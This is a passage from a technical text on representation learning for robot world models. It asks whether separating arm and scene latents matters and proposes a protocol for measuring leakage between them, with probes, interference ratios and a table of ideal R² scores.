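### Whether readability is enough

If a policy receives the whole latent, it may be enough that both positions can be read from it. A network can recover the arm's position from u and v as (u + v)/√2 and the cup's as (u − v)/√2, so mixing the two positions loses no information. This may be one reason Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that disentangled latents reduced the data needed for later tasks.

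Separation matters more when a component uses only a few entries of the latent. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a cup while leaving a knife in place. If one entry mixes the two positions, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife. Removing such mixtures with DSReg improved results on all six of their tests, which covered image editing, control, prediction and the detection of unexpected changes. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so the gain came from how the information was arranged.

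Reusing a scene model with a new arm requires more than being able to read the arm and the scene separately from the latent. A linear probe could find the directions for the arm and the cup in IRIS, and an engineer could rotate the latent so that each had its own entries. But tests of the encoder alone would not show whether the forward model still predicts the cup from the old arm's commands, as in the earlier equation cup' = cup + 2a, where a was the command.

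### A protocol for measuring leakage both ways

A researcher could test a trained encoder as follows:

1. Choose 30 arm poses and 30 arrangements of the scene, and record all 900 combinations without contact. The arm and the scene then vary independently.
2. Keep the scene fixed and change the arm's pose. Measure how much z_world changes, and divide by how much it changes when only the scene does.
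3. Keep the arm fixed and change the scene. Measure how much z_self changes, and divide by how much it changes when only the arm does.
4. Train linear and network probes to predict the arm's pose and the cup's position from each part. Test them on poses and arrangements that they didn't train on, and repeat the training with shuffled labels as a control.
5. Repeat the tests on latents that the forward model has predicted 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead, since a joint predictor can mix parts that the encoder kept separate.

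The second and third steps resemble the interference ratio that Shi and colleagues used for FactorWorld. The probes are also necessary because a small change can still carry information. If z_world = (100c, a), moving the arm changes z_world much less than moving the cup does, but a probe can read the arm's position perfectly.

The fourth step gives four scores. For a and c as defined above, ideal probes would give these R² values:

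| Encoder | Arm from z_self | Arm from z_world | Cup from z_self | Cup from z_world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_self = a, z_world = c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z_self = a, z_world = (a, c) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z_self = u, z_world = v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z_self empty, z_world = (a, c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four scores are necessary. The empty z_self in the last row has no leakage from the cup, but it is useless.

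To test whether the division holds when the body changes, the researcher should also replace the arm with one of a different shape and colour and repeat the recordings with the same scenes. The researcher should then test reuse by freezing the scene model, training a new body model and measuring how much data the robot needs to recover its old performance. An undivided model of the same size should be trained on the same data, and a third model should keep the new encoder but reset the scene model, as Zhang and colleagues did for BRICKS-WM.

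Contact between the arm and an object needs a separate test because the two no longer vary independently. The researcher first has to decide whether a held hammer belongs in z_self or z_world, since otherwise the same result could count as either leakage or success. The researcher can then keep the arm in the same pose, record the gripper empty, holding the hammer and holding a cup, and check which part of the latent changes.
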